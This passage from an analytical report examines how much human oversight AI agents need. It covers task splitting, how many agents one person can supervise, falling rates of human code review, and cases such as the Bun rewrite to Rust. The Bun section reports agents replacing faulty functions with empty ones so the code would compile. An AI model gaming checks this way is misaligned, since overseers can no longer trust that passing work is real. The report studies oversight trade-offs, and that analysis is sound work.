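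The same team compared whole and split work on harder problems. They joined competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, in which each problem needs the answer to the one before, and tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains. In one design, the model attempted the whole chain in a single call. In another, it took one problem at a time and saw the full history. In a third, it took one problem at a time but saw only the previous answer, and a checker accepted or rejected each solution.

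| Design | Final answer right | All 16 answers right | Average input per chain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| Step by step, full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| Step by step, needed answer only, with checker | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

Splitting without a checker made almost no difference. The checked design got every chain right, while the single call got six wrong. By a standard test, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or about 6% for final answers alone. The checked design also gave the model much less to read than the unchecked split, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the checker.

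A single call already solved 91% of the chains completely, so splitting could help little. Checking helped far more on the arithmetic chains, where only about half were correct without it. Splitting therefore helps most when a task is well beyond the model's horizon, and a task that needed splitting last year may not need it with this year's model.

### Longer tasks in chat than through the API

People also split tasks informally when they chat with an AI, asking for one part, correcting it and asking for the next. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from Anthropic's API, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long a person would need for each task and judged whether the task had succeeded.

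On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of more than five hours. A straight line fitted to the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended beyond the data. In a summary of the study, Anthropic (2026) compares these figures with METR's 2-hour horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the sample.

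If the difference came entirely from people guiding the work, it would be strong evidence against claim (b), because a model steered by a person at every turn would have a horizon several times longer than the same model working alone. Appel and colleagues do suggest that conversation breaks complex tasks into smaller steps and lets users correct course after each one. Some of their other figures fit this explanation, since chat tasks succeeded more often than API tasks (67% against 49%) even though they would take a person longer on average (3.1 hours against 1.7).

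The kind of work probably doesn't explain the gap, although programming and mathematics make up 52% of API use and only 36% of chat use, and Claude judges software tasks harder than personal ones. Software requests in chat would take a person 3.3 hours on average, and 61% of them succeeded. That is well above the success rate for all API tasks, which are shorter on average.

Users' choice of tasks is a more serious alternative explanation. METR gives every model the same tasks, while Claude's users choose tasks they expect it to complete. Long tasks take more effort to set up, so users may attempt only the most promising ones, which would keep the success rate high on long tasks even if conversation didn't help. Appel and colleagues point out that business customers choose work that suits automation, while chat users choose work that benefits from going back and forth.

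The API figures also don't cleanly measure what a single call can do. Each record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it may be only one step in an agent's work. Claude has to judge whether that step succeeded without seeing what happened next.

The 3.5-hour figure is also fragile because it may depend on how the tasks are weighted. Across all records, the API tasks averaged 1.7 hours in length and succeeded 49% of the time. A falling line fitted to all records equally would pass through that point, so it would reach 50% below 1.7 hours. The published line is fitted to averages for each kind of occupational task, which may give a rare kind as much weight as a common one.

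Claude's judgment is the weakest part of the measurement. Appel and colleagues compared its ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and claim only that they are directionally accurate. Claude can see whether a user seemed satisfied in the conversation, but not whether the program ran the next day or the client rejected the report. In METR's tests, a program scores the finished work. If a user thanked the model for a long piece of work with a hidden mistake, that would lengthen the chat horizon, while the same mistake would shorten METR's. The nineteen hours could therefore reflect a large benefit from splitting, or none.

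### Work that resists splitting

Splitting works best when a person can list the pieces before starting and check each one quickly. When debugging a complex system, a person can't list the pieces in advance, because each fix exposes new problems. They can still divide the work one step at a time, but then they have to read each result and decide what to do next, which is most of what an agent would have done. Writing up each piece would also take far longer than the assumed 3 minutes.

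Other tasks fail the second condition. If a half-hour piece takes half an hour to check, as a recommendation about research strategy might, checking the 23 attempts takes more than 11 hours, longer than doing the whole task by hand. With the other assumptions unchanged, splitting the task into sixteen pieces saves time only if each check takes less than about 17 minutes.

Pieces that are each correct can also conflict when joined. One call may write dates with the day first while another expects the month first, and both pass their checks. Sixteen pieces have 15 joins if each affects only the next. If any piece can conflict with any other, 16 pieces have 120 pairs that could conflict, while six pieces have only 15. Writing a contract or designing a program's main structure is closer to this second case, so joining takes much more than 2 minutes per piece, and the best split has fewer, longer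 pieces.

A piece can also take longer than its share of the original task, because whoever does it has to understand the context first. If each half-hour piece needs ten extra minutes of reading, the 1-hour design succeeds on 63% of pieces instead of 71%, and the expected number of calls rises from 23 to 25. The person can avoid this by writing more background into each prompt, but then splitting the task takes longer.

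Splitting works best for recurring work. If an office does the same kind of 8-hour job twenty times, it can write up the sixteen pieces once and reuse them, which cuts the splitting time from 48 minutes per job to under 3. If a programmer then writes code that passes each answer to the next call, the procedure becomes a fixed pipeline, and automatic tests can do many of the checks.

METR counts a job as long only if several people couldn't easily divide it, so its long tasks are mostly ones that don't split well into short AI calls. Many of an office's own 8-hour jobs may divide more easily, and on those the agent's lead over split calls could be much smaller than METR's tasks suggest.

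## Supervising several agents at once

So far, we have considered one person supervising one task. But while an agent works towards its next checkpoint, that person can check another agent. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep busy at once. It matters to an office with more work than staff because it determines how much work each person can get through in a day.

### A formula from robot research

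The idea comes from researchers who wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops too far. The robot then needs some of the person's attention, the interaction time, before it can work alone again. The fan-out is

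$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

If a robot runs alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can deal with four other robots during the eight minutes, so the fan-out is five.

The "+1" counts the robot that the person is currently dealing with. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the interaction time, which leaves out the robot being instructed if it stands still while it waits. A gated agent stands still while it waits for approval, so with a fan-out of nine, eight agents are working and one is under review.

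To apply the formula to the running example, assume agents work four times as fast as people. The 8-hour task then takes two hours to run. At the assumed 20 approval prompts per hour of task length, a prompt comes every 45 seconds. The best checkpoint interval from the earlier section, about 2 hours 40 minutes of task length, takes about 40 minutes to run.

| How the person supervises | Agent runs alone for | Attention it then needs | Fan-out |
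|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 45 seconds | 10 seconds | 5.5 |
| Approves every step, plus 20 seconds to switch between agents | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Checks each segment | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 |
| Checks each segment, plus 20 seconds to switch | 40 minutes | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 8.5 |

Switching between agents cuts fan-out by more than half when the person approves every step, but barely reduces it when they check each segment. Task length doesn't appear in the first two rows because prompts come just as often on a 30-minute task as on an 8-hour one.

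These figures are probably too high. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows, so the interaction time for one robot alone underestimates the time each robot needs in a group.

They also found that people left robots alone for much less time than the robots could manage. At first, they measured neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. Video recordings showed that users redirected robots before the robots ran into trouble, and set them short goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. People may treat AI agents the same way, and someone who checks an agent every ten minutes can't use the formula's 40.

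### Queues before the limit

With nine agents, the person in the example would go from one five-minute check to the next without a break. But the agents avoid waiting only if they stop at evenly spaced times. If two agents stop together, one has to wait, and if no agent stops for ten minutes, the person can't use that idle time for later checks.

Queueing theory has a standard model of this situation, in which one repairer looks after several machines. If there are $N$ agents that run for $R$ minutes on average, and reviews average $r$ minutes and vary at random (with an exponential distribution), the share of time in which the person has nothing to check is

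$$P_0 = \left[\sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^n\right]^{-1}.$$

The table gives the results for 40-minute runs and 5-minute reviews. The last column gives the number of agents that would do the same amount of work if they never had to wait.

| Agents running | Person busy | Average wait before a review | Equivalent agents without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 1 minute | 2.9 |
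| 6 | 61% | 4 minutes | 5.5 |
| 7 | 69% | 6 minutes | 6.2 |
| 9 | 83% | 9 minutes | 7.4 |
| 12 | 95% | 18 minutes | 8.5 |

Going from six agents to twelve raises output by about 55% but makes the average wait more than four times as long. Because the person can finish only twelve reviews an hour, adding agents can never raise output above what nine agents would produce if they never had to wait.

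The practical limit may be closer to seven agents. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those operators controlled vehicles, and nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to office reviews. But attention faded in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, which suggests that people would check less reliably over a full day than over a short session.

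Cummings and Mitchell also studied how waiting reduces the number of drones that one person can control. In their simulation, an operator supervised four highly automated drones that had to attack targets at set times. They add the waiting time to the interaction time in the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1.$$

Drones in the simulation sometimes waited in a queue for the operator, but most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. Accounting for these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%. The reduction was still 36% under management by exception, where the system acts by itself unless the operator objects. This removes most of the queues, but people still lose track of what each drone is doing.

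If the person in the example takes five minutes to notice each request, this formula gives a fan-out of 5 with checkpoints and 1.1 with approval of every step, so with step-by-step approval the person could hardly supervise a second agent. But the formula is stricter than an office needs. A drone that waits too long may miss its target or crash, while a waiting software agent usually loses only time, and the office can start extra agents to make up for it. Waiting is a problem there mainly when a result is urgent.

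### Longer horizons and fan-out

As agents improve, a person can leave them alone for longer, but fan-out doesn't grow as fast as the time horizon. If a review takes a fixed time $r$ and each hour of task length costs $a$ minutes to run, the earlier approximation for the best interval between checks gives

$$s^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{r\,T_{50}}{a\ln 2}}, \qquad \text{fan-out} \approx 1 + \frac{60\,s^*}{4\,r},$$

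where the 4 is the agent's assumed speed. The interval grows with the square root of the horizon, so quadrupling the horizon roughly doubles the number of agents one person can supervise. The next table uses the exact formula, with the same assumed costs as before (a 5-minute review and 2 minutes per hour of task length, here treated as the computing bill alone). Its last column counts the hours of skilled work that pass review for each hour the person spends checking, with no queues.

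| 50% horizon | Best interval (task length) | Run time between checks | Fan-out | Finished work per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 hour | 15 minutes | 4 | 6 hours |
| 4 hours | 2.7 hours | 41 minutes | 9 | 20 hours |
| 16 hours | 6.4 hours | 97 minutes | 20 | 59 hours |
| 64 hours | 14 hours | 210 minutes | 43 | 144 hours |

Finished work grows somewhat faster than fan-out because fewer segments fail.

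The best interval follows a square root only when computing costs money. If computing were free, a failed segment would waste only the reviewer's time, and the best interval would be $1/\lambda$, or about 1.4 times the horizon. The person would check the 4-hour agent every 5.8 hours of task length and could supervise 18 agents, but 63% of the segments would fail. Finished work per hour of checking would rise by only a quarter, from 20 hours to 25. An office with cheap computing and overworked reviewers should therefore check less often than the earlier section recommends.

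The result depends even more on the assumption that review time is fixed. If reviewing instead takes a share $q$ of the time the work would take a person, and agents are four times as fast as people, the fan-out can never exceed $1 + 1/(4q)$, however long the horizon. That limit is 3.5 agents if $q$ is a tenth. With the 27% measured in GDPval, it is 1.9, so one person couldn't keep even two agents busy. An hour of checking would then cover at most 3.7 hours of skilled work, however fast the agents were.

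Without any review, the person's attention no longer limits the number of agents. A hundred unattended agents would finish fifty 8-hour tasks an hour. Under a constant hazard rate, 12 or 13 of those would be right, five times as many as one person could finish with checkpoints. But the other 37 or 38 would fail, and the office would have no way to tell which.

Even unattended agents need someone to choose and explain their work. If explaining a job takes 5 minutes for the 30-minute task and 20 minutes for the 8-hour task, as assumed earlier, one person can keep only 2.5 agents busy on the short task and 7 on the long one. This supports claim (b), that the autonomy premium grows with task length. The limit doesn't apply to jobs that arrive already described, such as refund emails. A desk with thousands of these could run any number of unattended agents, but only 5.5 per clerk if the clerk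 approves every step. The premium there is large even though the tasks are very short, which counts against claim (a).

An office with one 8-hour job gains nothing from a high fan-out. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. If one target remains, two robots won't reach it any sooner than one.

### Parallel agents at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI already run many agents in parallel. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI measured its coding agents' run time in 8-hour workdays. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total run time had been less than people's total working time.

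Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure means 24.8 hours of agent run time per 8-hour human day, including failed runs. It does not measure how much more work got done. Because agents can work overnight, the same figure could describe roughly three agents during office hours or one agent running around the clock.

OpenAI also reported that a growing share of researchers ran four or more agents at once. The count is each researcher's daily peak and includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself. A person who starts one agent that starts three subagents counts as running four, although they may be supervising only one. The figures therefore overstate fan-out as used here, meaning the number of agents that one person's attention can keep working.

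Both measures kept rising. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's November update, gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times the figure for May. That is 46 hours of run time, or about two agents working around the clock. September's figure of 3.1 was per human workday, so the rise to 5.7 understates the growth if people took weekends off. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers had peaks of at least four agents at once, and over 10% had peaks of at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

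OpenAI didn't measure what stopped researchers from running more agents. Its September report says computing power may become a more important constraint, and there are signs that it was already scarce. When security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models in August, the computing allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so researchers evidently had other uses for it. That computing went to training experiments, though, and what agents can do for researchers also depends on having enough computing to run them.

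In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. This suggests that the company hadn't set a tight common limit on agent spending, because differences in people's work and habits explain a tenfold gap more easily than a shortage that affected everyone.

Reviewing agents' work and deciding what they should work on could each plausibly limit how many agents a researcher can usefully run. People often had to step in on the longer tasks, and Infobae reports that researchers described some of the agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In the November interviews, researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, only some of the pre-training researchers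 described developing ideas together with an agent. If people have to supply the ideas, the number of good ideas limits how many agents are worth running. The data fit all three explanations. Use grew elevenfold in five months, so researchers in May were probably well below any such limit.

### A company that doubled its output

Much stronger evidence that review is the limit comes from an anonymous software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The data included 196,212 pull requests and the company's records of who used AI tools and when.

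Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's pool of code reviewers grew by half while total pull requests more than tripled, so the load per reviewer doubled.

Reviewers responded by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. Multiplying these shares by the number of pull requests gives about 1.7 times as many reviews with comments, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, and about nine times as many pull requests that no person reviewed. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. Each person therefore did hardly any more careful review than before, as the formula would predict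 if each review takes a fixed amount of attention.

The other two limits, AI spending and the supply of work, seem to have mattered little. The company did not cap AI spending, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Developers also did not run short of work, since they produced 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes.

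The company relaxed review, however, so it didn't stop output from doubling. By the end, bots reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Review still caused some delay. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, adjusted for size.

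The study is limited evidence about fan-out because He and colleagues didn't count how many agents each developer ran at once, and the developers used everything from code completion to agents. Developers also didn't receive the tools at random. After comparing developers with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.46 times to AI, with a wide range across methods, and the rest of the doubling to company-wide trends. They also chose a favourable case, with generous budgets and many new code repositories. In older repositories, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

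### AI reviewers and automatic tests

Software could lift the cap on how many agents a person can supervise by doing the reviewing. In the fan-out formula, it can help either by rejecting bad work before a person sees it or by replacing the person's review.

Rejecting bad work before the person reviews it brings a modest gain. In the running example, 63% of segments pass, so the person reviews 1.6 attempts for each one accepted. If automatic tests caught every failure and the agent tried again, the person would review only segments that pass. Each agent would run for about 63 minutes between reviews, on average, and the fan-out would rise from 9 to about 14. To supervise many more agents than that, the person has to stop reviewing some of the work that passes the tests, or review it faster.

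He and colleagues' company stopped reviewing some AI-written code, and the results were encouraging. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, though this could be because the total number of pull requests grew so much. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. These measures would miss defects that take months to appear, or code that nobody understands well enough to change. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

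Tests and AI reviewers can be wrong, which matters for unattended work. METR's comparison with human judgement showed that work can pass automatic tests and still fall well short. An AI reviewer that misses as many faults as the careless human reviewer in the earlier section would leave just as many finished tasks wrong. Human review is imperfect too, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But it is easier to recognise a dangerous command than to decide whether a program does what the customer wanted.

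In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid, which takes up some of the attention the comments are supposed to save. The most common use of AI was to understand a change (79%), which might shorten the part of interaction time that Olsen and Wood call context switching. A quarter used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved their attention, and 13% to 23% had it generate comments autonomously. Interviews in the study suggest that rising volume pushes developers towards AI review, so an office that adds agents may end up with less human review without deciding to.

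The same decline appears outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of pull request, including those without traces of AI. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

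AI can't explain all of the low review rate among fleet operators, because half of their work already went unreviewed before the study could detect any AI use. Pull requests with traces of AI were also reviewed less often than others, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted by something other than their number of pull requests. The people who submit the most code seem to get the least review, whether a person or AI wrote it. Running many agents turns more people into high-volume contributors.

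## Cases where task length does not predict the value of autonomy

In the last section, the number of agents one person could supervise depended more on review time than on task length. Task length can mislead an office in other ways too. Before using it to choose between an unattended agent, a gated agent and a bounded design, the office should check whether a delay would be expensive, whether software can recognise a good result, whether only experts could judge the work, and whether longer tasks are harder for AI in its own field.

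### Short tasks that can't wait

Responding to a security alert is usually a short task. An analyst looks at a warning that someone may have broken into a computer, decides whether it is real and, if so, cuts the computer off from the network. Delay is harmful because intruders soon move to other machines. CrowdStrike (2026), a security software company, calls the time this takes the breakout time and reports that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal intruders in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. It also reports that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

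To illustrate the effect of a person's delay, suppose the chance of a breakout is the same in each minute, consistent with the 29-minute average. The response times below are invented.

| Who responds | Time until the computer is cut off | Chance the intruder has already moved |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone (5 minutes to notice, 10 to investigate) | 15 minutes | 40% |
| Gated agent (1 minute to investigate, 5 waiting for approval) | 6 minutes | 19% |
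| Unattended agent | 1 minute | 3% |

Approving the agent's request takes the analyst perhaps ten seconds, but the wait makes a breakout about five times as likely.

The unattended agent will also cut off some computers that nobody has broken into. Suppose one alert in a hundred is real, the agent wrongly cuts off 5% of the harmless computers, and each mistake wastes an hour of someone's work. An analyst who caught all these mistakes would save about 3 minutes of work per alert. But waiting for approval would cause about 1.5 extra breakouts per thousand alerts, so dropping the approval is better if a breakout does more harm than the loss of about 32 hours of work, which it very probably does. The analyst can still review the decision afterwards and reconnect the computer. If the agent's action were permanent, such as wiping the machine, waiting for approval would be much easier to justify.

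Customer-service requests are short too, but the case for an unattended agent is weaker. The invented refund for the broken lamp has a task length of six minutes and takes the agent four steps. If each approval takes ten seconds, the clerk spends 40 seconds approving them, or 11% of the task length. The customer may wait far longer, because if emails arrive evenly around the clock and clerks work eight hours a day, two thirds of the emails arrive outside working hours and wait eight hours on average. That wait matters little for a refund, but it does matter for a traveller locked out of a hotel room.

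A shop that gets 2,000 of these emails a day would need 22 hours of clicking to approve each step, or almost three clerks. Removing the approvals would save that time but let more mistakes through, and both the time saved and the mistakes grow in proportion to volume. If a wrong refund takes half an hour to fix, the approvals are worth keeping as long as they prevent more than one mistake in every 45 emails, whether the shop gets 20 emails a day or 2,000. Higher volume does make it worthwhile to write a good fixed pipeline, which reduces the agent's advantage over bounded designs.

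Urgency is therefore a better reason than volume to ignore task length. It may be uncommon, though, since most of the deployed systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* didn't have to respond in real time.

### A long job that software could check

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Most of its code was in the programming language Zig until May 2026, when its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days, using about 50 workflows (loops that hand out work to agents, have it reviewed and apply the corrections) and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025,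 and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

Judging by length alone, this should have failed. Three engineer-years is about 5,400 hours of work. Under a constant hazard rate, even an agent with a 40-hour horizon has practically no chance of getting through that without a fatal error. Sumner's agents made plenty of errors, but several kinds of automatic check caught most of them:

- Bun's existing test suite doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so it also worked on the new version. On Linux it makes almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when the whole suite passed on every platform, and he confirmed that no tests had been skipped.
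- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 agents then worked through in parallel.
- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for ways it could be wrong.

These checks took most of the 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the code in about two days, but none of it compiled at that point.

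Human review would have taken far more time. The final change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take a reviewer about 2,000 hours, more than a third of the time Sumner thinks the job would have taken by hand. Sumner read many of the changes himself, but he mainly checked that the AI reviewers were catching the right problems.

The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in Zig checked a condition and also updated a list. The Rust compiler removes such checks from the version people download, so the update was lost there, although it still worked in the version developers use for testing. The new Bun still worked well enough for Anthropic to put it into Claude Code in June, and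 Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy.

Few long jobs have such favourable conditions. The Bun team had already written the tests, and the old program fully described what the new one should do. Someone building a new product of the same size would have neither. The job was also easy to divide because each of the 1,448 Zig files could be translated separately. METR would probably count much of this work as many short tasks, although untangling the dependencies between files was harder to split.

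Sumner was also much more involved than "unattended" suggests. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files first, and monitored the loops for most of the 11 days. When agents were replacing faulty functions with empty ones to make the code compile, he changed the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within hours. He planned the steps, as in a fixed pipeline, and agents worked unattended on each piece. The rewrite therefore doesn't measure the autonomy premium, but it shows that a very long task doesn't always need frequent human review. An office should ask whether it has tests that would reject a wrong result, or could write them before the agent starts.

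### Long research that only experts could judge

Agents did much worse on long tasks that no program could score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that chatbots adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented computing for experiments and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed each agent's paper.

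The agents surveyed the literature, did all of the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without human help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the scaffold. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

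Both authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents soon gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of the kind it had looked for could exist. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

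The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of self-review. The reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In the Bun rewrite, a failed test came with an error message showing where to look. An agent can't tell from a "weak reject" which new idea to try, so this kind of automatic check is much less useful even when it is right. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the reviewers would recognise good work, because neither agent produced any.

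This evidence is thin. There were only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they acknowledge could have affected the design. The researchers did rerun one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures, though this agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days.

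Length alone could also explain the result. The original papers took people months, far beyond any horizon METR has measured. The Bun rewrite would have taken people even longer and it succeeded, which suggests that the ability to check the work matters. But Sumner also had a stronger model, 55 times the budget and a job that was easy to divide, and these differences may also explain the success.

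For work like this, the timing of human checks may matter more than their number. A person who reviewed the plan at the start would probably have approved it, and the review at the end came after the six days had passed. A check would have been useful five to 14 hours in, when the agent was about to drop its best idea. An office could have the agent stop and ask before abandoning its main approach. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the person could tell a weak experiment from a dead end.

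### When longer does not mean harder

METR's curves treat the time a task takes a person as a measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, separated the two, using results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method that testing companies use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. If an AI has ability $\alpha$ and a task has difficulty $\theta$, the chance of success $p$ follows

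$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\theta, \qquad \theta = f(\log_2 T) + \text{noise},$$

where $T$ is the human time and the function $f$ converts it into difficulty for an AI. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, and the result predicted held-out tasks better on all 12 of the measures they tried.

Their $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, a 25-minute job is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 5-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An office that supervises 25-minute jobs more closely than 5-minute ones because they take longer is probably wasting effort.

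An AI's success also depends on features of a task other than its length. When an AI tried the same task several times, it either always passed or always failed in 83% of cases. If only task length and the AI's overall ability affected success, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. This is another reason to try an agent on the actual job first.

Differences between fields are even larger. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also mention that when METR repeated its analysis on video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes humans only weakly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

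In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the largest study of ordinary office work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that task length had only a weak effect on AI success. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 language models, on tasks from a US government list of what people do in each occupation. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers did. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long, and in half of the 22 job families, length had no statistically significant effect.

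The study bears directly on the claim about long tasks because each answer came from a single call, the simplest bounded design. The fitted curve gives about 65% success on 30-minute tasks and 57% on 8-hour tasks. Unless an unattended agent did better on long tasks than on short ones, its lead over the single call could grow by at most 8 points between those lengths. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, the single call's success rate would have dropped from 65% to 34%, so the lead could have grown much more. Claim (b), that the premium grows with length, is therefore doubtful for work of this kind.

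But the design of the study may have made long tasks look easier. Every prompt contained all the information needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. A 700-word answer seems unlikely to replace 20 hours of work, the average for tasks in computing and mathematics, so raters may often have judged only part of the job. They also couldn't see whether the work held up later. Errors in the estimated task times would flatten the curve too, though Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR.

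The field of work mattered more to success than task length did. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair (counting only the text-based parts of those jobs). On the overall curve, tasks would have to differ in length by a factor of a thousand to produce a gap that large, but the average legal task was only twice as long as the average repair task.

Conversely, short tasks can be hard for agents, as with work on a computer screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer workflows that people have timed. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks in the group that takes people longest, 57% of those in the middle group, and 44% of those that people find easy. Agents struggled more often with longer tasks, but an office that let them work unsupervised on every quick screen task would still often be disappointed.

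### How much length should count

How much length matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. As an earlier section showed, reviewing an agent's result once, and doing the job by hand if it is wrong, saves time when the success rate $p$ times the task length $L$ exceeds the review time. If the review takes a share $q$ of the task length, the time saved is

$$(p - q)\,L.$$

For given values of $p$ and $q$, a longer task only makes the gain or loss bigger. The next table uses the invented agent with a 4-hour horizon and a Weibull shape of 0.6. This agent succeeds on 82% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of 8-hour tasks.

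| Review time as a share of task length | Time saved, 30-minute task | Time saved, 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (assumed, good automatic tests) | 24 minutes | 158 minutes |
| 27% (the average in GDPval) | 16 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 60% (assumed, expert judgement) | 7 minutes | −120 minutes |

On the 30-minute task, the agent saves time however hard the result is to check. On the 8-hour task, the same agent saves more than two and a half hours or loses two, depending only on how hard the result is to check. An office therefore needs to know more about checking before it hands over a longer task. Review takes relatively more time on short tasks than the table implies, because opening and understanding any piece of work takes a fixed amount of time.

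How well someone can state the goal in advance is another possible predictor besides length, but it overlaps heavily with how easily software can check the result, since anyone who can write a complete test has already stated the goal. A clear goal doesn't always make the result easy to check, though. The research agents had a clear question and the conference's own review form, and that wasn't enough to recognise a good answer. I would therefore give checkability more weight than a clear brief when choosing a design for a long task.

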